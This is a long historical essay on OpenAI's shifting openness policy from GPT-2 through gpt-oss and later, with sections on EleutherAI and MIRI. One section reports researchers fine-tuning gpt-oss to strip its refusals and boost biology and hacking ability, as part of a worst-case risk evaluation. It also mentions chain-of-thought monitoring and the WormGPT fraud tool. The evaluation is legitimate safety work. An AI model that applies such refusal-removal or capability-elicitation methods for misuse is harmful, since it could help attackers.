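Many researchers thought OpenAI had behaved badly. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some had called the decision to withhold the full model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published the most detailed criticism within weeks of the announcement. It said OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before other researchers could, and the press had responded with headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". It also said OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers but no proper risk assessment, and that outsiders could not check the dangers or look for remedies without the model. This last point, the many-eyes argument, was probably the best objection, because OpenAI was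 asking the public to accept its judgement of its own model.

EFF also doubted that withholding would help much, since powerful organisations could build similar models themselves. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It is stronger for governments than for small-time fraudsters, who could not train GPT-2 but could download it. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he conceded that they were, but argued that the danger called for more openness, so that researchers could study the tools and guard against them.

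EFF's broader fear was that other companies would copy OpenAI and stop publishing. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to hold back data and code, and the custom of openness was one of the few pressures on them to release either. If a respected laboratory broke that custom, even with good reason, others would find it easier to break it for bad reasons. Google had released BERT, an earlier language model, in full only a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

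Defenders of the staged release mostly argued that it was good practice for handling later models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* said that considering misuse before a release was the only sustainable path for the field. Even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, laboratories would one day build a model that wasn't, and by then they would need to have tried out partnerships, monitoring and rules for deciding what to release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, described the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

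EFF had denied that waiting would reduce the danger at all. OpenAI and its partners did use the delay to produce detectors, samples for training better ones, and studies of persuasion and extremism. But no detector was accurate enough when OpenAI released the full model. It went ahead because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI also addressed some of the criticism during the staged release. It gave four research organisations access to the unreleased model, and it published everything it had said it would consider publishing. EFF's complaint that there was no date or plan for a full release was fair in February but no longer applied by November. As a further improvement, the Stanford report suggested having a neutral board choose who gets early access, since auditors chosen by the developer might soften their findings for fear of being denied access next time.

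Brundage and colleagues had feared that safety reasons might be used as excuses, but OpenAI's safety concern about GPT-2 was probably real. The announcement did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and a month later OpenAI created the for-profit arm it had been discussing since 2017. But it gave away the full model within nine months and did not sell access to it in the meantime, so it gained little commercially from the delay.

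### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Both sides borrowed their language from software security. OpenAI had described its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software company about a flaw and giving it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. EFF replied that there was no company to tell, because the vulnerability lay in society. Gokaslan objected that security researchers usually wait about a month, not several. Others dismissed the delay as security through obscurity.

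Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether any of this reasoning applied to AI. Publishing research can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse, and which group gains more varies by field.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps most the people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Who falls into this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

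The same questions apply to defenders. It also matters how many more people will work on a defence once they know about the problem, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to deploy it everywhere it is needed.

Software flaws do well on nearly all these counts. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Disclosure also gives away little, because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Disclosure helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a bomb.

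Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was often closer to the locks. AI imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice, which is too useful to give up. Readers could likewise learn to distrust everything they see online, but then they would disbelieve true reports as well.

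Better detectors do not justify publication, because attackers can use them too. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news, partly to improve detection. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch. An attacker with a public detector can do the same. The main defenders may also gain little from publication, because a company such as Facebook employs enough AI researchers to discover most things for itself.

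Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They did not count the scientific and economic benefits of openness, which may still outweigh the harm. They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that a researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, since otherwise everybody can use that excuse. The same objection can be made to the Brown students' replication.

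The analysis is most convincing for fraud and propaganda. When attackers use AI to break into computers, the weakness they exploit is in software, which defenders can repair, so much of the older reasoning still holds. Shevlane and Dafoe also concentrated on deliberate misuse, but they noted in an appendix that if the danger is a defect in the AI, the remedy is to fix the AI, and outside researchers can help with that after publication. The many-eyes argument is therefore stronger for accidents than for misuse, as long as the developer can still get the repair to everyone who has a copy.

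### The feared harms in hindsight

GPT-2 did not flood the internet with fake news. OpenAI had also warned that it could be used for spam, phishing and political influence campaigns. Machine-written text did become common in all three, but only after much more capable and convenient models had appeared.

Looking back on this in 2024, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, wrote that it is hard to foresee how severe the effects of a risk will be, which is "a big problem" when people use imagined risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

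Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", introducing more capable systems step by step so that society can adapt to each. He is surely right about GPT-2, but withholding the weights was still defensible in February 2019, when nobody had much experience with such models and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice compared with a release that OpenAI could never undo.

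A staged release also needs good security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI mostly applied iterative deployment to models it kept on its own servers, starting with GPT-3 in 2020. It could change or withdraw those models if something went wrong, whereas once it had released one size of GPT-2, it could only decide whether to release the next.

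## OpenAI's closed models and its return to open weights, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It did not release the weights. On 11 June it began to offer GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, and customers had to apply for access.

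### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing its models. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could have used the weights, but small businesses could afford a shared service. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, whereas it could not recall a released model.

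OpenAI openly listed money first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the weights. The high cost of running the model explains why a service was useful, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights, since it could have offered both. Small businesses would still have bought access. But other companies with enough computers could also have run GPT-3 and sold access for less, so high running costs justify withholding the weights only if OpenAI needed the income.

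The safety reason was stronger. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and asked who would use it and how they might misuse it. It was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. It promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns. OpenAI had feared some of the same harms from GPT-2, but with GPT-3 it could act on them after launch.

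OpenAI's experience supported this approach. After about two years of running the API, it wrote that people often misused its models in ways other than those it had feared most. A developer that controls access can change its rules when it has guessed wrong about misuse, but one that has released the weights may not find out, because the misuse happens on other people's machines.

These controls also gave OpenAI a lot of power, because it decided which products developers could build on GPT-3 and which researchers could study it. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic programme, which admitted very few at first. In 2015 Altman had said that everyone would be able to use OpenAI's work, rather than "just Google", but the many people who could now use it had to do so on OpenAI's terms.

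OpenAI also had to satisfy an investor, Microsoft, which had put in $1 billion in 2019. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Microsoft's board had first approved $2 billion but settled on the smaller sum in the hope that it would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The lawyers also wrote that Microsoft quietly invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and obtained the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI. They were suing OpenAI and had a strong incentive to stress its commercial side. But if they described the terms correctly, releasing the weights of a leading model would have given away much of what Microsoft was paying for.

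### GPT-4 and Sutskever's "we were wrong"

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described the model's design and training, but when the company announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld those details as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI briefly cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

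OpenAI was more open about what GPT-4 could do and how it might cause harm. It published the model's exam results, including a score in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and a long account of the risks it foresaw. It released Evals, software that outsiders could use to test models. It also reported that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and argued that such forecasts are important for safety. This is fairly close to the mix that Bostrom had favoured for the later stages of a race, although he was ambivalent about publishing capabilities.

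Misuse is a poor explanation for much of what OpenAI left out, because knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has or how many chips trained it would help a rival laboratory a lot but be of no use to a spammer. Keeping such facts from rivals could still serve safety, since they might otherwise catch up and make the race closer. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would withhold the same facts, so the decision alone can't show which motive mattered more. OpenAI said it would give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It did at least cite competition openly, instead of using safety as an excuse for it, as Brundage and colleagues had feared developers might.

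According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy*, Sutskever said that the first priority in keeping the model closed had been to stay ahead of the competition. When The Verge asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He reasoned that AGI would at some point become "unbelievably potent", so it made no sense to open-source it, and he expected everyone to find this obvious within a few years (quoted on downes.ca). Sutskever had privately expected since January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, so he was disowning the laboratory's early public position more than his own.

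He explained himself further at Stanford University that April. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he agreed that open-source AI prevents power from concentrating in the hands of those who build it, an argument OpenAI's founders had first made eight years earlier. But he thought it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future. OpenAI had already closed its current models, although he did not consider them all that capable.

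By his own account, the main safety reason applied to later models, so competition is the likelier explanation for the secrecy around GPT-4. Defenders of the GPT-2 decision had argued that a laboratory should practise restraint before it needs to. That is a reason to withhold GPT-4's weights, but a weaker reason to keep the make-up of its training data secret, because outsiders looking for a model's faults need to know what it was trained on. Schmidt of Nomic AI made this complaint to The Verge, and most early reactions to GPT-4's secrecy were negative.

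### Access instead of ownership

OpenAI's definition of openness had moved from sharing AI to sharing its benefits, privately in 2016 and in its Charter in 2018. In March 2024, replying to a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI described what this meant in practice. It wrote that it advanced its mission by building "widely-available beneficial tools", including a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used every day. As examples, it cited an organisation that used its models to advise farmers in Kenya and India at a hundredth of the previous cost, and Iceland's use of GPT-4 to preserve the Icelandic language. It mentioned open-source contributions only in passing.

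These are real benefits, and most of the people who receive them could not have run GPT-4 at home. But someone who uses a hosted model can't keep it, inspect it or stop its owner from changing it. Free access doesn't satisfy the power-distribution argument, because one company still controls the model. It fits the counterbalance argument better. If OpenAI can identify attackers and cut them off while everyone else uses the model to defend themselves, well-meaning people gain more than they would if everybody had the weights. The public would then depend on OpenAI to cut off the right people and to remain well-meaning itself.

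Later that month OpenAI described using this control in its reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that had asked for views on open-weight models. OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If it had released the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without contacting OpenAI. This is good evidence that a developer can stop people from using a closed model. It doesn't show that the hackers carried out fewer attacks, since they may have turned to other tools.

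In the same comment, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky under its Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, OpenAI rates models as Low, Medium, High or Critical for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In 2024 its rule was to deploy a model rated High or Critical only if safeguards could bring the risk down to Medium. OpenAI admitted that users who have the weights can often remove such safeguards, but thought that this mattered little so far. If that was correct, fear of catastrophe was not a good reason to withhold GPT-4's weights, though ordinary misuse, caution about the future and business interests were still possible reasons.

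OpenAI accepted open weights for some models. It had released the weights of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text, and it wrote that such releases helped academic research. It also observed that many companies release weights to promote their brand, recruit staff and attract outside developers. It wanted developers of very expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks before any release. These tests would include assessing how dangerous someone could make an open model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI thought smaller models should be exempt, because testing could use up much of their budget and discourage new developers.

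OpenAI also expected the abilities of the best models to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did. It therefore wanted society to prepare, for instance by giving the operators of power grids and similar systems early access to new models, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. On this view, keeping a model closed mostly gives society more time to prepare. The delay helps more against cyberattacks than against forged text, because programmers can use it to repair software.

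### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2022

Musk's lawsuit also made public an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. By then anyone could download Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI's leaders worried that a language model would follow. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on ordinary computers, and he wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought that this would make rivals less likely to put out models of similar strength, and that new projects would find it harder to raise money (Willison 2026).

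Altman was proposing openness for nearly the opposite of the reason he gave in 2015. A free model from the leading laboratory would reach many users, but it would also take customers and investors away from newcomers, leaving fewer organisations able to build such models. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors mean less danger, so someone could defend the plan on safety grounds, though the published passage contains no such defence.

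Text messages from the same year show some disagreement about motives. According to Heath, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible and set standards for the growing number of developers. She added that this would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition in the long term. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks just because Stability AI was about to release a similar one, saying that doing so was "not in line at all with my motivations". Neither mentioned safety in the messages Heath published.

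Six months later Sutskever told The Verge that open-sourcing AI was a bad idea. His view is compatible with the messages, because he was warning about future AGI and they concerned a fairly weak model. But the messages show that in 2022 OpenAI's leaders considered a model of GPT-3's level safe enough to give away if doing so would hurt a competitor. In 2020 OpenAI had cited misuse as a reason for keeping GPT-3 on its servers.

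OpenAI did not carry out the plan. It released ChatGPT that November, and Microsoft then invested another $10 billion. Several of the people deciding what to publish also came to own valuable shares. Heath reported that Sutskever's vested stake was worth about $4 billion in November 2023, and Brockman revealed at the trial that his was worth about $30 billion. Brockman had once asked in his diary what would "take me to 1 billion". He testified that the mission was his main motive and money a secondary one.

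### The trial and its outcome

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the non-profit he had helped fund, which had since become a company worth $852 billion. The case was mainly about OpenAI's legal structure, but both sides used the founders' early remarks about openness.

The exhibits supported each of them in part. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes two emails from 2015. In November, Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind" to convey the idea of digital intelligence that would be "freely available to all". In October, Altman had proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Altman was therefore already planning to restrict some releases before OpenAI existed, so Musk could hardly have believed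 that it would publish everything.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also confronted Musk with his "Yup" of 2016, then asked whether xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, had made its advanced versions of the Grok model open source. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running account of the trial. His answer makes his complaint against OpenAI less convincing, though it has no bearing on whether openness is safe. Musk and Altman, OpenAI's two original co-chairs, had both gone on to run companies that kept their most advanced models closed.

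Altman defended OpenAI with a version of the power-distribution argument that does not require publishing anything. He testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The 2017 record supports him on this point. In notes from that August, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, described an "ironclad agreement" against any one person having absolute control of AGI as Brockman and Sutskever's only non-negotiable condition. But they wanted to share control within OpenAI, which is much narrower than giving AI to everyone.

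On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit expired. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as too late. She also dismissed the related claim against Microsoft. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original mission or whether that mission required it to publish its models. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

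### The return to open weights

By the time of the trial, OpenAI had partly reversed its policy. On 31 January 2025 Altman answered questions on Reddit, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a strong open-weight model. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that he was in favour when asked whether OpenAI would publish its research. On releasing weights, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed "a different open source strategy". Willison (2025) quotes the rest of his answer, which said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

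Altman said in the same session that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years (Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*). A company gives up less by releasing a model when its customers can already download a similar one from somebody else. Sutskever had predicted less than two years earlier that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise, and Altman did not say that the risks had turned out to be smaller.

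Customers were asking for open models too. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (Willison (2025)). A service on OpenAI's servers can't easily offer the last two. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) much the same, and thought OpenAI would find it harder to justify staying completely closed as its competitors caught up.

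OpenAI announced its open-weight project in March 2025 and postponed the release in July because of safety concerns, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's recent closed models, and could run on a single high-end chip. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The licence let anyone modify the models and use them commercially. OpenAI did not release the training data, and it called the models "open-weight" rather than "open source", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* noted.

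Some of OpenAI's reasons sounded like those of 2015. Altman wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and believed far more good than bad would come of it. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI wrote that open models help people in poorer countries and small organisations that can't afford closed ones. It added that capable open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails", by which it seems to have meant that people should build on American technology rather than that of authoritarian states. OpenAI was now partly concerned with which country's companies would have power, whereas in 2015 its founders had wanted to keep power from any one company.

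OpenAI also adopted the many-eyes argument, which its founders had not used at the launch. It offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems in gpt-oss, and promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the results. It also avoided training the models to make their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, look good. OpenAI had found that reading this text can reveal misbehaviour if the model has not been trained in that way. Researchers with the weights could develop their own ways of monitoring it. Finding faults would mostly help improve later models, because OpenAI could not repair copies already downloaded.

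OpenAI kept its best models closed. Brockman told reporters that the open models were "complementary" to the company's other products (Fortune, 2025). His 2016 version of the counterbalance argument required the AIs to have about the same capability. The gpt-oss models don't meet that condition, because OpenAI and its paying customers have stronger models.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker might use it

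The largest change since GPT-2 was in how OpenAI assessed the danger. In 2019 it released small versions of GPT-2 first and waited to see what people did with them. Before releasing gpt-oss, it tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the finished model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

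Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's own best methods to train one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They did not release either version.

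The team tested whether the altered gpt-oss models would reach the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, a stronger closed model, to be below that level, so the team used it for comparison. In biology, the team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

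| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Chinese open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

The biology training considerably improved the model's performance, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It became very good at answering written questions but still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran the outside tests, found it about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

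The hacking training achieved very little. On professional-level contest problems, any improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, which the model had to break into step by step, it never succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early. The team estimated it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional contest problems. An attacker searching public code for flaws can make that many attempts, but one working inside somebody else's network probably can't without being noticed.

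OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three groups of outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called highly urgent. This assessment was much more serious than the list of dangers OpenAI had published for GPT-2, though OpenAI still made the final judgement about its own product.

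The test has several limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. Their training data was fairly small and did not cover every skill, and other researchers had got better results from more elaborate tools. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would also need, so they were only an indirect measure of the danger. No test before release can measure what future fine-tuning methods will make possible. Those methods keep improving, and people will still have the gpt-oss weights when the methods are much better than OpenAI's were in 2025.

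OpenAI did not give the Chinese models in its comparison the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so their worst-case abilities are probably higher than the results suggest. This strengthens its conclusion about marginal risk, since gpt-oss would then have added even less to what attackers could already download. But the conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, which gpt-oss beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and the Qwen model came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI then found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Other companies' releases had raised the existing level of danger without making gpt-oss any safer.

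Wallace and colleagues noted that if every developer asks only how much risk its own model adds, a series of small steps can take open models to a dangerous level. Suppose that each release scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, and that everyone considers three points acceptable. After ten releases, open models score 30 points higher. They therefore recommended that developers also consider the absolute risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss by checking it against the High level. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might one day reach that level, and that developers would need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

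### What OpenAI has opened and withheld since

OpenAI's leading models have remained closed, and by 2026 the company had much better safety reasons for this. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A year earlier, gpt-oss could not break into a simulated network without hints. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards, which it can enforce because the model runs on its own servers.

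OpenAI's *Research* page lists nine announcements under releases between July and early November 2026, and none is of an open-weight model. OpenAI did open-source the software that connects Codex, its programming agent, to the tools Codex works with, at its developer conference in September, according to 智东西's *刚刚，OpenAI版Muse来了！* (2026). Outsiders can use and inspect that software, but they have to obtain a model separately. Google did something quite similar with TensorFlow in 2015.

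Keeping Astra closed may not keep its abilities scarce for long. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models on a general index in September were closed, but the next four were open. Estimates put open models about four months behind closed ones. If the gap is similar in hacking, companies that supply important software have only a few months to find and fix its flaws with closed models before attackers can download a comparable model.

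### How far safety, cost and competition explain the changes

Cost explains why OpenAI became a business. Once it believed it needed billions of dollars a year, it needed something to sell, and it could not easily sell models that other companies could host for less. But this pressure has existed since 2020, so it cannot explain why OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025.

Competition explains the timing much better. OpenAI considered releasing an open model in 2022, when it feared that Stability AI would release one first, and released gpt-oss in 2025, after DeepSeek and others had caught up. It withheld GPT-4's methods when it was ahead and had the most to lose by sharing them. If safety had been the main consideration throughout, OpenAI would probably have released its older models once it was confident that they were fairly harmless. By March 2024 it did not consider even GPT-4 especially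 risky, yet in August 2025 it still had not released the weights of GPT-3, a far weaker model.

Safety has influenced what OpenAI is willing to release more than when it wants to release something. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, paid for an expensive test and published the limitations, none of which helped it catch up with DeepSeek. The model it released was also below the High level, when OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI would probably keep Astra closed for commercial reasons anyway. But a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself is dangerous enough to justify withholding its weights on safety grounds alone, which was never clearly true of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

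## EleutherAI and the test of outside scrutiny

When OpenAI offered prizes in 2025 to outsiders who found safety problems in gpt-oss, it relied on an argument that volunteers had acted on five years earlier. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. EleutherAI published a large collection of training text called the Pile at the end of 2020, the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

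EleutherAI is a good test case for the many-eyes argument because its members had no product to protect and wanted others to study its models. Researchers have now had several years to look for dangers in open models, so there is some evidence about what they find and whether anyone can fix it.

### The 2021 case for releasing a large model

EleutherAI defended its plans in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, arguing that some important safety research requires a large trained model, which researchers outside the big companies couldn't get. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is especially dependent on this access because a customer who sends text to a company's server never sees the model's inner workings. Small models are only a partial substitute, since some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI also thought that the first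 AI to transform society might simply be a much larger model with GPT-3's design. If so, safety researchers could learn a lot from models that already existed.

EleutherAI was confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not end the world, because GPT-3 had been around for about a year without causing a catastrophe. It didn't know when larger models might become that dangerous, and it wanted researchers to do the safety work before then. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, for example, because nobody could know what such a system might be able to do.

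EleutherAI also argued that withholding models achieved very little. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came the moment OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple, well-known design worked if made big enough. After that, anyone with enough money could build one. EleutherAI listed six large models other organisations had already announced, and pointed out that if volunteers with donated computers could build one, almost anyone could. It called limiting access to protect society "security through obscurity", and suspected companies of security theatre, since they lost little or nothing by putting a model behind a paid service and claiming to have contributed to safety.

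EleutherAI's argument is a problem for the original case for openness. In 2015 OpenAI had mostly promised to publish research, and EleutherAI was now arguing that published research had done nearly all the harm, so also releasing weights would add little more.

The argument also depends on who the dangerous people are. EleutherAI expected the worst 1% of malicious actors to cause more than 99% of the damage and to be rich enough to train their own models. Like EFF's similar argument about GPT-2, this fits governments better than small-time fraudsters. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool reportedly built on GPT-J that criminals could buy on an online forum to write fraudulent emails. WormGPT was fairly crude and probably did little harm, but its maker was the sort of person EleutherAI's argument had left out.

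EleutherAI had motives besides safety. The group began as a hobby project during the pandemic, according to the notes for *When hackers take on AI*, an Open Source Initiative podcast with Leahy. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later wrote in a statement for US senators that its founders thought withholding GPT-3 was stifling innovation and research on the technology's limitations and biases. People who enjoy building models and want others to build on them have their own reasons to conclude that release is safe. But EleutherAI was not selling anything, so its safety argument is easier to take at face value than OpenAI's argument for keeping GPT-3 on its servers.

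### Leahy's changes of mind

Leahy had faced the same question in 2019, when he built his replica of GPT-2 as a student. He trained it for about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used (Leahy, 2019, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*). He planned to release the full model, but first he published his reasons and asked people to argue with him. Several did, including people from MIRI, who persuaded him that a release would set a bad precedent. In an *Addendum* he admitted that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, although the technical details were nearly identical. He therefore regarded his restraint as mostly symbolic. He wanted developers to get used to cooperating before somebody copied a model that mattered.

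A year later he was helping to copy GPT-3. He told VentureBeat that convincing digital content was getting cheaper to produce, and that this trend would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". He thought EleutherAI could be most useful by letting academics and others with few resources study the models, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". His focus had shifted from the example he would set for other developers, which he had been thinking about in 2019, to marginal risk, which he considered low for a model that many companies were already building.

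In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company. That July it published a policy for controlling dangerous information, under which it classifies each project as public, private or secret. He has since campaigned against the race to build superintelligent AI and opposed the open release of powerful models.

This is a smaller reversal than it seems, because EleutherAI had always planned to stop releasing models at some point. But it never worked out where that point was. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post included no guidance on models between those sizes. Size was also a poor measure of danger. The larger gpt-oss model has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but is far more capable, and OpenAI needed an expensive series of tests to decide whether it was safe to release. A group of volunteers would struggle to pay for such tests.

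### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

MIRI had itself recently become much more secretive when its staff argued with Leahy. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was trying to work out basic concepts for thinking about AI that does what its designers intend, and it worried that these concepts might also help people build more powerful AI. Its discoveries might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks the largest possible error and so makes a computer's results more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, MIRI would want everyone to have them. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to inventing programs that recognise cats,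 even though nobody needs it to run them, and then publishing them might do harm. MIRI thought it could take many years to tell which comparison was right, so it preferred to wait before publishing.

Its other reasons had more to do with productivity. Researchers who knew their ideas might be dangerous tended to avoid having them, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took a lot of time. MIRI compared its work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with the few outsiders working on the same problems, which it called "a real cost and not worth dismissing".

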